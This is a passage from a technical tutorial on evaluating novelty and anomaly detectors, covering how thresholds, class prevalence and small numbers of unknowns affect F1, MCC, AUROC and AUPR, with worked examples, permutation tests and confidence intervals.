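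The invented detector's F1 peaks at 0.42, when it flags about 90 inputs, 40 of which are unknown. By Bayes' rule, an input exactly at that threshold has a 21% chance of being unknown, which is half the peak F1.

The same rule explains why an uninformative classifier does best by flagging everything. If it is calibrated, it gives every input the same probability, the prevalence π. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 2π / (1 + π), so the threshold is half that, π / (1 + π). This is slightly less than π, so every input's probability exceeds the threshold.

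This can produce absurd results in a system with many labels. Lipton and colleagues trained classifiers to assign 26,853 subject headings to medical articles, choosing each heading's threshold to maximise the average F1 over headings. The best F1 for the heading "Platypus" was 0.00047, which put its threshold at 0.00023. The classifiers assigned several rare headings like this one to more than a third of the test articles.

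An alarm can also depend on the other inputs in the batch. An input with a 10% chance of being unknown gets flagged if it has the highest probability in its batch. In a large batch where every other input has a 50% chance, the best F1 is close to 2/3 and the threshold is close to 1/3, so the same input is not flagged. This makes little sense for a safety monitor, since the input is equally dangerous in both cases.

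Few novelty detectors can use the rule directly, because it needs the probability that an input is unknown. Converting a novelty score into that probability requires the prevalence of unknowns and some idea of how they score, and a developer has neither before unknowns appear.

### Macro F1 when the unknown is one class among many

Macro F1 is harder to interpret when a system sorts inputs into K known classes plus one class for everything unknown. Lang and colleagues describe the metric as very common for such systems in language processing.

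Suppose a system has ten known classes with an F1 of 0.95 each and an unknown class with an F1 of 0.10. Its macro F1 is

(10 × 0.95 + 0.10) / 11 = 0.87.

The system is nearly useless at finding unknowns, but its macro F1 is high. If its F1 on unknowns rose to 0.50, macro F1 would rise only to 0.91. Missed unknowns also count as false positives for the known classes the system assigns them to, but this hardly lowers those classes' scores when unknowns are rare.

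More known classes make the problem worse. CLINC150, a collection of requests to a digital assistant, has 150 known classes. With the same per-class scores, macro F1 would be 0.94, and perfect detection of unknowns would add only 0.006.

A reader can in principle recover the unknown class's F1 by multiplying macro F1 by K + 1 and subtracting the sum of the known classes' F1 scores, but rounding usually makes the result too inaccurate to use. With ten known classes, and with macro F1 and the known-class mean both rounded to two decimals, the result can be off by 0.1, which is as large as the unknown class's F1 in the example. Some of the studies that Lang and colleagues surveyed avoid this problem by reporting F1 separately for known and unknown inputs.

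### Does it matter that F1 ignores true negatives?

Powers's main complaints about F1 are that it ignores true negatives and that guessing can inflate it. In his example, "water" is a noun about 90% of the time, so a part-of-speech tagger that always labels it a noun has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.95 for nouns, even though it never recognises the verb. Powers reports that developers have raised their F1 by replacing statistical methods with such guesses.

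This works only because nouns are the common class. When the positive class makes up 1% of inputs, flagging everything gives an F1 of about 0.02. Powers himself accepts F1 as reasonable for someone who cares about only one class, and he agrees that the almost countless irrelevant documents in information retrieval don't matter. Finding rare unknowns is a similar task.

On a fixed test set, F1 reflects the true negatives indirectly, through the false alarms, as AUPR does. The exception is a detector that catches no unknowns, because its F1 is 0 however many false alarms it raises.

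*Evaluation* (2020) adds that recall, precision and F1 do not correct for chance. This matters more when unknowns are rare, but a reader can account for it by comparing F1 with the baselines given earlier.

### The balance of errors and F-beta

A more serious objection for safety monitoring is that F1 fixes the balance between misses and false alarms without asking the operator. The half-F1 rule shows what that balance is. If one missed unknown does as much harm as k false alarms, the operator should flag any input whose probability of being unknown is above 1 / (1 + k). Setting this equal to F1 / 2 gives

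k = 2 / F1 − 1.

The implied k is about 3.7 for the invented detector, whose best F1 is 0.42, and 19 for a detector whose best F1 is 0.10. The implied harm of a miss therefore depends on how good the detector is, even though the real harm depends on what happens when an unknown gets through.

Suppose a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. The threshold that does the least harm for the invented detector then catches 88 of the 100 unknowns and raises about 1,220 false alarms, for a total harm equal to about 2,440 false alarms. The threshold with the best F1 misses 60 unknowns, and its total harm equals about 6,030 false alarms. But a team that tuned for F1 would reject the less harmful threshold because its F1 is only 0.12.

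F-beta lets the user change the balance. In counts,

F-beta = (1 + β²) × TP / ((1 + β²) × TP + β² × FN + FP).

Each miss counts β² times as much as a false alarm in the denominator of F-beta. F2 therefore favours recall, F0.5 favours precision, and β = 1 gives F1. The same argument about flagging one more input gives a best threshold of F-beta / (1 + β²).

That threshold still depends on the detector's own score, so β does not correspond to a fixed cost. In the example, β would have to be about 8.7 for F-beta to be highest at the threshold with the lowest total cost, and another detector would need a different value. An operator who knows k can calculate the total cost directly and doesn't need F-beta. Changing β also doesn't change F-beta when the detector flags exactly as many inputs as there are unknowns, because precision and recall are then equal and any weighted mean of them has the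 same value.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells of the confusion table:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, averages 0 for random guessing, and stays the same if the two classes swap roles. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend it over F1 for all two-class problems with a fixed threshold. Four of their invented cases show where the two metrics differ.

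| Positives | Negatives | TP | FN | FP | TN | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.95 | −0.03 |
| 50 | 50 | 47 | 3 | 45 | 5 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| 11 | 89 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 88 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 90 | 9 | 1 | 89 | 1 | 0.17 | −0.19 |

In the first and most striking case, the classifier flags 99 of 100 inputs and recognises no negatives. But positives make up 91% of that test set, the reverse of the situation with rare unknowns. When positives are rare, both metrics are low. MCC is still easier to interpret in the last row, because its negative value means that the classifier does worse than chance. Readers can tell this from the F1 of 0.17 only if they know that flagging everything would score 0.18.

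As unknowns get rarer, the values of MCC and F1 get closer. *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall* (2023) proves the result in its title for the case where true negatives grow without limit and the other three counts stay fixed. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If the detector flags exactly as many inputs as there are unknowns, MCC equals F1 minus the FPR, and with rare unknowns the FPR at that threshold is tiny.

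On the card payments, MCC at the four thresholds is 0.84, 0.65, 0.33 and 0.17, against F1s of 0.84, 0.62, 0.22 and 0.06. MCC ranks the thresholds in the same order as F1, and it still depends heavily on which one is chosen. Like F1, it doesn't use the operator's costs. It is also undefined for a detector that never raises an alarm, although Chicco and Jurman argue for setting it to 0 in that case.

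*The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (Chicco and Jurman, 2023) proposes MCC as the standard metric for two-class problems. For comparing novelty detectors before deployment, MCC would be a worse choice than AUROC because it requires every researcher to choose a threshold, while AUROC needs none. A method could then win because of how its threshold was chosen.

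## How the share of unknowns in the test set moves the scores

Like the choice of threshold, the share of unknowns in the test set changes a published score even when the detector stays the same. The share affects AUPR as well as F1.

Detector B, which spreads its unknowns evenly among the higher-scoring half of the known inputs, shows how large the effect is. Its TPR is twice its FPR until it has caught every unknown, so the formula for precision reduces to 2π / (1 + π) at every level of recall. The AUPR has the same value. Working this out for four prevalences gives:

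| Prevalence | AUROC | AUPR | Best F1 | Chance-corrected AUPR | Lift of AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.091 | 1.82 |
| 1% | 0.75 | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.010 | 1.98 |
| 0.1% | 0.75 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 2.00 |

As with precision earlier, neither correction removes the effect of prevalence.

A third correction, precision gain, works at a single threshold. Flach and Kull (2015) proposed it as the chance-corrected precision divided by the precision. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, shows that it equals 1 − FPR / TPR, so it doesn't depend on the prevalence. For B it is 0.5 in every row. But Flach and Kull plot it against recall gain, which does depend on the prevalence, so the area under their curve can still change. For detector A, which puts half of its unknowns at the top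 and scatters the rest, that area is 0.50 at a prevalence of 50% and 0.99 at 1%. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, consider it hardly usable when positives are extremely rare. At a prevalence of 1%, a recall of 0.5 has a recall gain of 0.99, so the upper half of the recall range takes up only about the last hundredth of the recall-gain axis.

### Benchmarks with shares from 0.19% to 90%

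Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, list the share of anomalies in widely used benchmarks. The table shows some of them. A random detector's AUPR is about equal to this share. The last column is the F1 of flagging every sample as an anomaly, calculated from the share.

| Benchmark | What the detector judges | Share of anomalies | F1 of flagging everything |
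|---|---|---|---|
| UCR | points in a time series | 0.19% | 0.004 |
| MVTec | pixels in product photographs | 3.33% | 0.06 |
| WaDi | readings from a water system | 5.77% | 0.11 |
| PSM | readings from computer servers | 27.76% | 0.43 |
| MVTec | whole product photographs | 72.93% | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10, one-class | small photographs | 90% | 0.95 |

MVTec appears twice because testers can score a detector on finding either the photographs that show a defect or the defective pixels. For CIFAR-10, testers treat one of the ten classes as known and the other nine as anomalies, so 90% of the test images are anomalies and a random detector has an AUPR of 0.90.

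*A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that testers of out-of-distribution detectors usually adjust the data to equal numbers of known and unknown inputs. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), an influential paper on such detectors, assumes that both kinds of input are equally likely in its "detection error" metric, which is the plain average of the error rates on known and unknown inputs.

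Hermary and colleagues plot "metric landscapes", surfaces that show a metric's value for every combination of TPR and true negative rate at a fixed share of anomalies. When that share drops from 50% to 5%, the AUROC surface does not change, but the AUPR surface falls by at least 0.2 over most of its area and by up to 0.4 in places.

Some values they read off the surfaces should be treated with caution. They put F1 at about 0.5 for a TPR of 1 and a true negative rate of 0.6 when 5% of inputs are anomalies, but the formula gives 0.21. They also find that a detector can have an AUPR of 0.75 on balanced data without catching any anomaly. The area under a straight line from a precision of 1 at zero recall to a precision of 0.5 at full recall is 0.75, so the value probably comes from the interpolation that Davis and Goadrich warned against. Computed as average precision, it would be 0.5.

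The same paper simulates random guessing, with 100 runs at each ratio from 99:1 to 1:99. The average AUROC and AUPR match the baselines given earlier, but single runs vary. At some ratios, the runs that scored above 0.5 on AUROC exceeded it by as much as 0.25 on average, so Hermary and colleagues warn that one lucky run could score about 0.75. F1 varies much less from run to run.

Hermary and colleagues don't give the number of inputs per run, but the figure of 0.25 strongly suggests about 100, with one unknown at the extreme ratio. If a test set has a single unknown, the AUROC is the share of known inputs that the unknown outscores. Under random guessing, every value from 0 to 1 is about equally likely, so the values above 0.5 exceed it by 0.25 on average. The warning applies to test sets with very few unknowns, whatever their share. In UCR, only 0.19% of points are anomalous, but that is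 about 27,000 points.

### Returning training anomalies to the test set

Developers can change the share of unknowns in the test set without collecting new data. *Anomaly Detection* (Fourure, Javaid and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of splitting a labelled data set when the detector should learn only from known inputs. Both begin by setting aside a fraction of the data for testing and removing the anomalies from the rest, which becomes the training set.

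The first protocol uses the removed anomalies only to set the threshold. It chooses the threshold so that the share of training data flagged equals the share that was anomalous, then applies it to a test set that excludes the removed anomalies. The second protocol moves them into the test set, then sets the threshold so that the detector flags as many test inputs as there are anomalies. Reusing anomalies this way is tempting because they are scarce.

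If anomalies make up a share α of all the data and the developer sets aside a fraction β for testing, the second protocol gives a test set in which their share is

α / (α + β × (1 − α)).

A smaller β leaves fewer known inputs in the test set but the same number of anomalies. With a small enough β, almost everything in the test set is an anomaly.

Fourure and colleagues tried this with a one-class support vector machine, a standard detector that learns a boundary around the known data. They ran it 100 times on each of three data sets: Arrhythmia (452 examples, 14.6% anomalies), Thyroid (3,772 examples, 2.5%) and Kddcup (494,020 network connections, 19.7%). In Kddcup, as is customary, they treated the connections labelled "normal" as the anomalies. The table gives their average scores. The test shares and the F1 of flagging everything are calculated from the formulas.

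| Data set | Training anomalies | Data set aside | Share in test set | F1 | F1 of flagging everything | Average precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | left out | 20% | 15% | 0.451 | 0.25 | 0.481 | 0.809 |
| Arrhythmia | returned | 20% | 46% | 0.715 | 0.63 | 0.770 | 0.806 |
| Arrhythmia | returned | 5% | 77% | 0.867 | 0.87 | 0.924 | 0.803 |
| Kddcup | left out | 20% | 20% | 0.102 | 0.33 | 0.299 | 0.736 |
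| Kddcup | returned | 20% | 55% | 0.762 | 0.71 | 0.653 | 0.735 |
| Kddcup | returned | 5% | 83% | 0.940 | 0.91 | 0.872 | 0.735 |
| Thyroid | left out | 20% | 2.5% | 0.446 | 0.05 | 0.488 | 0.935 |
| Thyroid | returned | 20% | 11% | 0.647 | 0.20 | 0.719 | 0.931 |
| Thyroid | returned | 5% | 34% | 0.781 | 0.51 | 0.880 | 0.929 |

Using the threshold that gave the best F1 on the test set raised the F1 scores in the 5% rows further, to 0.888 for Arrhythmia, 0.971 for Kddcup and 0.803 for Thyroid. The AUROC hardly changed in any of these comparisons.

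Flagging every input in Arrhythmia would give an F1 of 0.872, slightly higher than the detector's 0.867. Kddcup has the lowest F1 of the three data sets under the first protocol and the highest under the second, but its AUROC is the lowest under both.

The larger share of anomalies explains only part of Kddcup's rise in F1 from 0.102 to 0.762. Based on the averages, the detector caught about 10% of the anomalies and flagged about 22% of the known inputs under the first protocol. At that threshold, raising the share of anomalies to 55% would have lifted F1 only to about 0.16. But the second protocol also lowers the threshold so that the detector flags as many inputs as there are anomalies. The detector then caught 76% of the anomalies at an FPR of about 29%. Fourure and colleagues prove that adding anomalies to the test set raises the expected F1 of any imperfect detector at a fixed threshold,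 and raises it more if the threshold is adjusted to the test set.

Both protocols were in use when they surveyed the field, sometimes on the same data sets, and many papers did not fully describe their splits. Other papers copied scores for competing methods from earlier work instead of rerunning those methods, so their tables could mix results from the two protocols.

Fourure and colleagues advise researchers to return the training anomalies to the test set, because testing on more anomalies makes the results less noisy. On Arrhythmia, with 20% of the data held out, this cut the standard deviation of the AUROC from 0.065 to 0.020. They also advise reporting only the AUROC, without F1 or average precision.

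### What would be lost without F1 and average precision

Their own Kddcup results show the problem with that advice. Under the first protocol, the detector flagged known inputs about twice as often as anomalies. Its F1 was 0.10, while flagging the same number of inputs at random would have given about 0.20. The AUROC was still a respectable 0.736, because most of the anomalies ranked just below the wrongly flagged known inputs and above everything else. An operator who could check only a fifth of the connections would find more anomalies by picking connections at random than by using the detector.

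F1 and average precision from different splits can't be compared, as Fourure and colleagues say, but it is misleading to call the metrics biased, as they do. Precision changes with the prevalence because the share of false alarms itself changes. Siblini and colleagues, who work at a payments company, say that this dependence isn't bad in itself, since it reflects part of the difficulty of the task. They say precision-based metrics have become popular for rare positives because false alerts annoy customers and waste staff time. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, share the earlier worry that the AUROC can depend mostly on thresholds nobody would use.

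These scores depend on the share of unknowns in the test set, which is usually an arbitrary result of how someone built the set. A developer can still use precision but calculate it for a deliberately chosen share.

### Re-weighting to an expected prevalence

The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the detector on the whole test set and compute the TPR and FPR at every threshold.
2. Choose the prevalence expected in use, written π₀.
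3. At every threshold, compute precision as π₀ × TPR / (π₀ × TPR + (1 − π₀) × FPR).
4. Plot these values against recall, which stays the same, and calculate average precision or F1 from them as usual.

Siblini and colleagues get the same result by counting each false alarm as w false alarms, where

w = π × (1 − π₀) / (π₀ × (1 − π)).

The list of ten inputs from the start, with unknowns at ranks 1, 3 and 6, has a prevalence of 30%. For an expected prevalence of 1%, w is 42.4. Precision at the three unknowns changes from 1.00, 0.67 and 0.50 to 1.00, 0.045 and 0.023, and average precision falls from 0.72 to 0.36.

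The first value stays at 1.00 because no known input outscored the top unknown, and zero false alarms multiplied by 42.4 is still zero. Seven known inputs are too few to distinguish an FPR of zero from one of 5%, a difference that decides whether the detector is usable at a prevalence of 1%. Re-weighting changes the proportion of unknowns but adds no evidence about the FPR.

Two checks show that the formula works when the test set is large. Williams trained a classifier on artificial data and drew its precision-recall curve for 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives. When he re-weighted this curve to one positive for every ten negatives, it closely matched the curve he measured with 500 positives and 5,000 negatives. Siblini and colleagues used a set of card payments with 0.17% fraud and discarded random legitimate payments until the share of fraud reached a chosen level. The average AUPR over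 1,000 repetitions was very close to the re-weighted AUPR.

Discarding known inputs to reach the right prevalence is a common alternative to re-weighting, but Brabec and colleagues recommend against it. They used a standard image classifier to find agamas, a kind of lizard, in a data set where one picture in a thousand showed one. To draw the precision-recall curve for a prevalence of 1%, they either re-weighted the full set or cut it down to 5,000 pictures. Thirty random cuts gave noticeably different curves. At an FPR of 0.1%, a cut set yields only about five false alarms, compared with about 50 for the full set of about 50,000 pictures.

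The accuracy of re-weighted precision therefore depends on the relative errors in the TPR and FPR measured on the test set. Brabec and colleagues prove that if each rate is accurate to within a tenth of its value, re-weighted precision is off by at most 0.1 at any prevalence. Suppose a detector has a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.001, and the expected prevalence is 0.1%. Precision is then 0.38. If the true FPR differed by just 0.0005, which looks negligible in a table of false positive rates, precision would be 0.55 (at an FPR of 0.0005) or 0.29 (at an FPR of 0.0015).

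Siblini and colleagues suggest setting π₀ to the lowest prevalence a developer expects after deployment, to show the worst case, or to a historical average, to monitor a detector over time. If the prevalence is uncertain, *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) recommends drawing the curve for several values.

### The best detector can change with the prevalence

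Re-weighting can also change which detector ranks first. The table below compares detector B with one that scores a tenth of the unknowns above every known input and the rest at random. The AUPRs are calculated from the two detectors' ROC curves.

| | AUROC | AUPR at 50% | AUPR at 10% | AUPR at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector B | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Rival | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

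A benchmark with equal numbers of known and unknown inputs would favour B, while one with 10% unknowns would favour the rival. As unknowns get rarer, B's early false alarms hurt its score more, and the rival's few clean detections count for more. Brabec and colleagues show the same kind of reversal for F1 and the AUPR. They warn that researchers could pick whichever prevalence makes their method win, and they recommend plotting the score against the prevalence instead of publishing one number.

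Re-weighting the AUPR to 50% positives as a neutral reference can still change how it ranks models. Siblini and colleagues compared how different metrics rank 30 models on each of more than 600 data sets. On the four where positives made up less than 1% of the data, the re-weighted AUPR ranked the models more like the AUROC than like the ordinary AUPR. Re-weighting to 50% gives up most of the AUPR's emphasis on false alarms, which is the usual reason for reporting it.

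Averaging over data sets has a similar flaw. *Scalable anomaly detection via a univariate Christoffel function* (2026) summarizes each algorithm's average precision over 47 data sets in one plot, so a score of 0.3 counts the same whether random guessing would score 0.01 or 0.25. The paper also groups its results by the share of anomalies, which makes them easier to interpret.

### When the scores change along with the prevalence

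Re-weighting assumes that only the share of unknowns differs between the test set and deployment. Known and unknown inputs must each score as they did in the test set. If either group scores differently, the TPR or FPR will be wrong, and so will the re-weighted precision.

How sessions are split between training and test sets can affect scores far more than the prevalence of anomalies does. In *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026) tested six detectors on activity logs from a distributed file system, in which 2.9% of sessions are anomalous. With a random split, average precision was between 0.98 and 1.00, but nearly every test session contained the same events, in the same numbers, as some training session. Keeping such matching sessions on the same side of the split lowered average precision to between 0.62 and 0.87.

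Anomalies made up between 2.5% and 7.0% of those test sets. Most of that range is above 2.9%, which would raise average precision, so the share of anomalies can't explain the fall. Unfamiliar sessions were harder for the detectors to classify. Nobody could have predicted the fall, or the fifth-place detector's move to first, by re-weighting the random-split results.

Using a wrong rate in the formula can still produce less error than ignoring the prevalence. In the futures-market study by Huang and colleagues, the measured precision was 0.18 in the pool with the lowest share of real announcements. The formula predicts 0.23 for that pool when it uses the TPR from the pool where every candidate was real, whereas carrying precision over from the other pools predicted 0.955.

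A novelty detector's TPR is harder to trust than its FPR. A developer can keep measuring the FPR on fresh known inputs after deployment, but nobody knows in advance which unknowns will turn up. Drawing a separate curve for each kind of unknown helps, because an average over easy and hard kinds applies only if they turn up in the same proportions after deployment as in the test set.

### AUPR-In or AUPR-Out

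The AUPR also depends on which class counts as positive. AUPR-Out starts from the inputs that look most novel and measures what share of the flagged ones are unknown. AUPR-In starts from the inputs that look most familiar and measures what share of the accepted ones are known. At a prevalence of 1%, detectors A and B score as follows.

| | Detector A | Detector B | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
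| AUPR-Out | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| AUPR-In | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.99 |
| Chance-corrected AUPR-In | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |

AUPR-Out favours A, whose first alarms are all correct. AUPR-In favours B, because half of the known inputs look more familiar to it than any unknown, and a system could accept all of those without missing an unknown. AUPR-Out is therefore the natural choice when people review the alarms. AUPR-In suits a system that acts on its own when an input looks familiar enough and requests help with the rest. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (2020) calls AUPR-In the central metric because it reflects how well the detector identifies known inputs.

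When unknowns are rare, AUPR-In barely varies between detectors. Random guessing scores 0.99 in this example, and A and B would score 99% and 100% when rounded to whole percentages. Comparing detectors by AUPR-In therefore requires extra decimals or a correction for chance. When unknowns are the majority, as in the one-class version of CIFAR-10, random guessing scores 0.90 on AUPR-Out and only 0.10 on AUPR-In.

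When a test set has roughly as many unknowns as knowns, the choice of metric has little effect on the score. For example, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers* (2018) reports an AUPR-In of 96.5%, an AUROC of 95.7% and an AUPR-Out of 94.3% for one detector.

Papers on language data generally report both versions, according to Lang and colleagues, but usually treat known inputs as positive in their other metrics. A result labelled only "AUPR" is therefore ambiguous, though readers can sometimes tell which version it is from the share of unknowns. If unknowns make up 5% of the test set, random guessing has an AUPR-In of 0.95, so a published AUPR of 0.60 must be AUPR-Out unless the detector is much worse than guessing.

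## Telling a weak detector from chance when unknowns are few

A test set of 100,000 inputs can still contain only ten unknowns. With so few, a detector that scores inputs at random will often get an AUROC far from the expected 0.5, so an AUROC of 0.65 may be due to chance.

### How far luck moves AUROC

AUROC is the average, over the unknowns, of the share of known inputs that each unknown outscores. If the scores are random and there are many known inputs, each share is about equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A number drawn that way has a variance of 1/12, so the average over P unknowns has a variance of about 1/(12P). The exact standard error for P unknown and N known inputs is

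SE = √((P + N + 1) / (12PN)).

With 10 unknowns and 990 known inputs, it is 0.092. Random AUROCs follow a roughly normal curve, so about one random detector in twenty scores above 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.092, or 0.65. The same calculation for other test sets of 1,000 inputs gives:

| Unknowns | Standard error | AUROC that one random detector in twenty exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.289 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.129 | 0.71 |
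| 10 | 0.092 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.042 | 0.57 |
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.53 |

With a single unknown, as noted earlier, a random detector's AUROC is uniform between 0 and 1.

Collecting more known inputs barely reduces the standard error. Adding 99,000 known inputs to the set with 10 unknowns lowers it from 0.0918 to 0.0913. Reducing it much further would require more unknowns.

The formula applies to random rankings, and a good detector's AUROC varies less. For the invented detector with a true AUROC of 0.95, the standard error calculated from its two normal curves is about 0.03 with 10 unknowns and 0.01 with 100. Ten unknowns are therefore plenty to tell it from chance, but usually too few to tell it from a detector with an AUROC of 0.92.

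### How far luck moves average precision

Another problem with average precision is that random guessing scores above the prevalence on average. Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, showed this with five documents, two of them relevant. He averaged the scores of all ten possible rankings and got 0.593, although the prevalence was only 0.40.

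Resta (2012), in *On the Expected Average Precision of the Random Ranker*, had already found a closed formula for this average. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, give a derivation that takes only a few lines. Take a test set of T = P + N inputs and an unknown at rank i. It counts toward its own precision, and each of the i − 1 inputs above it is unknown with probability (P − 1) / (T − 1). The expected precision at its rank is therefore

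(1/i) × [1 + (i − 1)(P − 1) / (T − 1)].

An unknown is equally likely to sit at any rank from 1 to T. Averaging the expression over all ranks gives the expected average precision, which is the earlier baseline formula in a different arrangement:

(1/T) × [H + (P − 1)(T − H) / (T − 1)], where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T.

For 10 unknowns among 1,000 inputs, H is 7.49 and the expected average precision is 0.016, compared with a prevalence of 0.010. For one unknown, the expected average precision is 0.0075, or 7.5 times the prevalence.

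Bestgen concluded that the prevalence is an excellent approximation of the score from random guessing once a collection has at least 600 documents, because the two then differ by less than 0.01. A difference that small is acceptable when the prevalence is 0.40. But when the prevalence is 0.01, a difference of 0.006 is more than half of it, and dividing the score by the prevalence gives random guessing a lift of 1.6.

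The average precision of a random ranking varies a lot around its mean of 0.016. Manzhos and colleagues also derive the variance, which gives a standard deviation of 0.014 for 10 unknowns among 1,000 inputs, nearly as large as the mean. The distribution has a long upper tail. An unknown comes first in 1% of random rankings, which alone adds 1/10 to the average precision, so at least 1% of random rankings score 0.10 or more, ten times the prevalence. On a normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation, 0.10 would be almost six standard deviations above the mean, so the usual rule of adding two standard errors doesn't work here.

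### A permutation test

A permutation test avoids these formulas by measuring what luck would produce on the actual test set.

1. Calculate the detector's AUROC or average precision.
2. Leave the scores alone and shuffle the labels, so that the same number of inputs count as unknown but chance decides which ones.
3. Calculate the metric again with the shuffled labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 9,999 shuffled results.
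5. Count how many are at least as high as the real result, add 1, and divide by 10,000. This is the p-value, the chance of doing at least this well if the scores had nothing to do with the labels.

The list of ten inputs from the start is short enough to check every set of ranks its three unknowns could occupy. There are 120 such sets, and 11 of them give an AUROC at least as high as the detector's 0.81. The p-value is 11/120, or 0.09, so an AUROC that looks good could easily be luck. Eleven sets also give an average precision of at least 0.72, the detector's score, but they are not the same 11. For example, ranks 1, 2 and 10 give a higher average precision than the detector's 1, 3 and 6, but a lower AUROC.

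The test assumes that any input could have had any label. This is reasonable for unrelated photographs, but not for consecutive frames of one video, which tend to get similar scores and the same label. For videos, a developer should shuffle the labels of whole clips.

### The best of several attempts

A developer who tries ten methods and publishes the best one has ten chances to get a high score by luck. Suppose all ten score inputs at random, independently of one another, on the test set with 10 unknowns and 990 known inputs. The best of them has an AUROC of 0.64 on average, and there is a 40% chance that at least one exceeds 0.65.

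Picking the best of several random rankings inflates average precision too. In Bestgen's example with five documents, one random ranking scores 0.593 on average, but the best of five scores 0.85. With 10 unknowns among 1,000 inputs, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of ten random rankings scores 0.10 or more.

Nelson, Ranisau and Petch (2023), in *Do Ensembling and Meta-Learning Improve Outlier Detection in Randomized Controlled Trials?*, ran six detectors on 838 data sets from seven clinical trials, looking for records that staff later corrected. They counted a detector as better than chance if the 95% confidence interval for its AUROC was entirely above 0.5. At least one of the six met this standard on 70.6% of the data sets, while the best single detector, Isolation Forest, met it on 60.3%.

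The higher figure describes a choice that nobody could make without labels. Some of the difference may also be luck. A useless detector has a 2.5% chance of meeting the standard, so the chance that at least one of five useless detectors with independent scores meets it is 12%. When Isolation Forest failed, one of the other five succeeded 24.9% of the time. Luck could account for up to about half of those successes, but probably less, because all the detectors scored the same records, so their errors must overlap.

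The permutation test can allow for this kind of selection. After each shuffle, the developer scores all ten methods against the shuffled labels and keeps only the best result. The developer then compares the published winner's score with these best-of-ten chance scores, rather than with the chance scores of a single method. Choosing the method on separate validation data also works, as long as the test data don't influence the choice.

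Publishing only the best of several random seeds inflates the score in the same way, but by less, because runs of one method are usually similar. Averaging over seeds removes the chance variation from training, but every run is still tested on the same ten unknowns, so the average depends on which unknowns those are. A small spread across seeds can therefore make a result look far more certain than it is.

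### Confidence intervals

A p-value doesn't measure how good the detector is, so a range of plausible values for the detector's score is also useful. The bootstrap estimates this range by resampling the test set.

1. Draw P unknowns at random from the P in the test set, putting each back before drawing the next, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Draw N known inputs from the N known ones in the same way.
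3. Calculate the AUROC or average precision of this new set.
4. Repeat 1,000 times and sort the results.
5. Take the values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% as a 95% interval.

Drawing the two groups separately keeps the prevalence fixed. Boyd, Eng and Page (2013), in *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve*, recommend this version of the bootstrap for the AUPR, but found that its intervals are unreliable when positives are few. They simulated 10,000 data sets at each of several sizes, with 10% positives and scores from known distributions, so that they could calculate the true AUPR and count how often the intervals contained it. The 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time, and approached that level only on large sets.

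Intervals from ten-fold cross-validation did worse. This method splits the data into ten parts, measures the AUPR on each and uses the spread between parts. In a few simulations, its intervals contained the true value less than 75% of the time. Boyd and colleagues attribute both failures mainly to the bias of AUPR estimates on small samples, since both methods rely on samples that are effectively smaller than the original.

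That bias can be large when unknowns are rare. Suppose a developer splits 1,000 inputs, 10 of them unknown, into ten parts, each with one unknown and 99 known inputs. By the formula above, random guessing has an expected average precision of 0.016 on the whole set and 0.052 on each part, so averaging the ten parts would roughly triple its expected score.

Boyd and colleagues recommend two simpler intervals. The binomial interval for a measured AUPR of θ is

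θ ± 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ) / P).

The sample size is the number of unknowns, P, not the total number of inputs. The interval computed directly on θ can extend below 0 or above 1. The logit interval avoids this by converting θ to η = log(θ / (1 − θ)), adding and subtracting 1.96 / √(Pθ(1 − θ)), and converting both ends back to the original scale. In the simulations, both intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time.

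For the invented detector's AUPR of 0.40, the logit interval is 0.31 to 0.50 with 100 unknowns and 0.16 to 0.70 with 10. The interval is nearly useless near chance, where a measured AUPR of 0.02 with 10 unknowns gives a range of 0.0002 to 0.63. The coverage tests also used only prevalences of 10% or higher, so they are weak evidence about test sets where unknowns make up 1%.

The bootstrap also fails when a detector perfectly separates a few unknowns from the known inputs. If ten unknowns outscore every known input, they do so in every resampled set, so the AUROC is always 1 and the interval has zero width. A permutation test can still show that the detector beats chance, but not that its true AUROC is 1.

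### Tied scores and the software that joins the points

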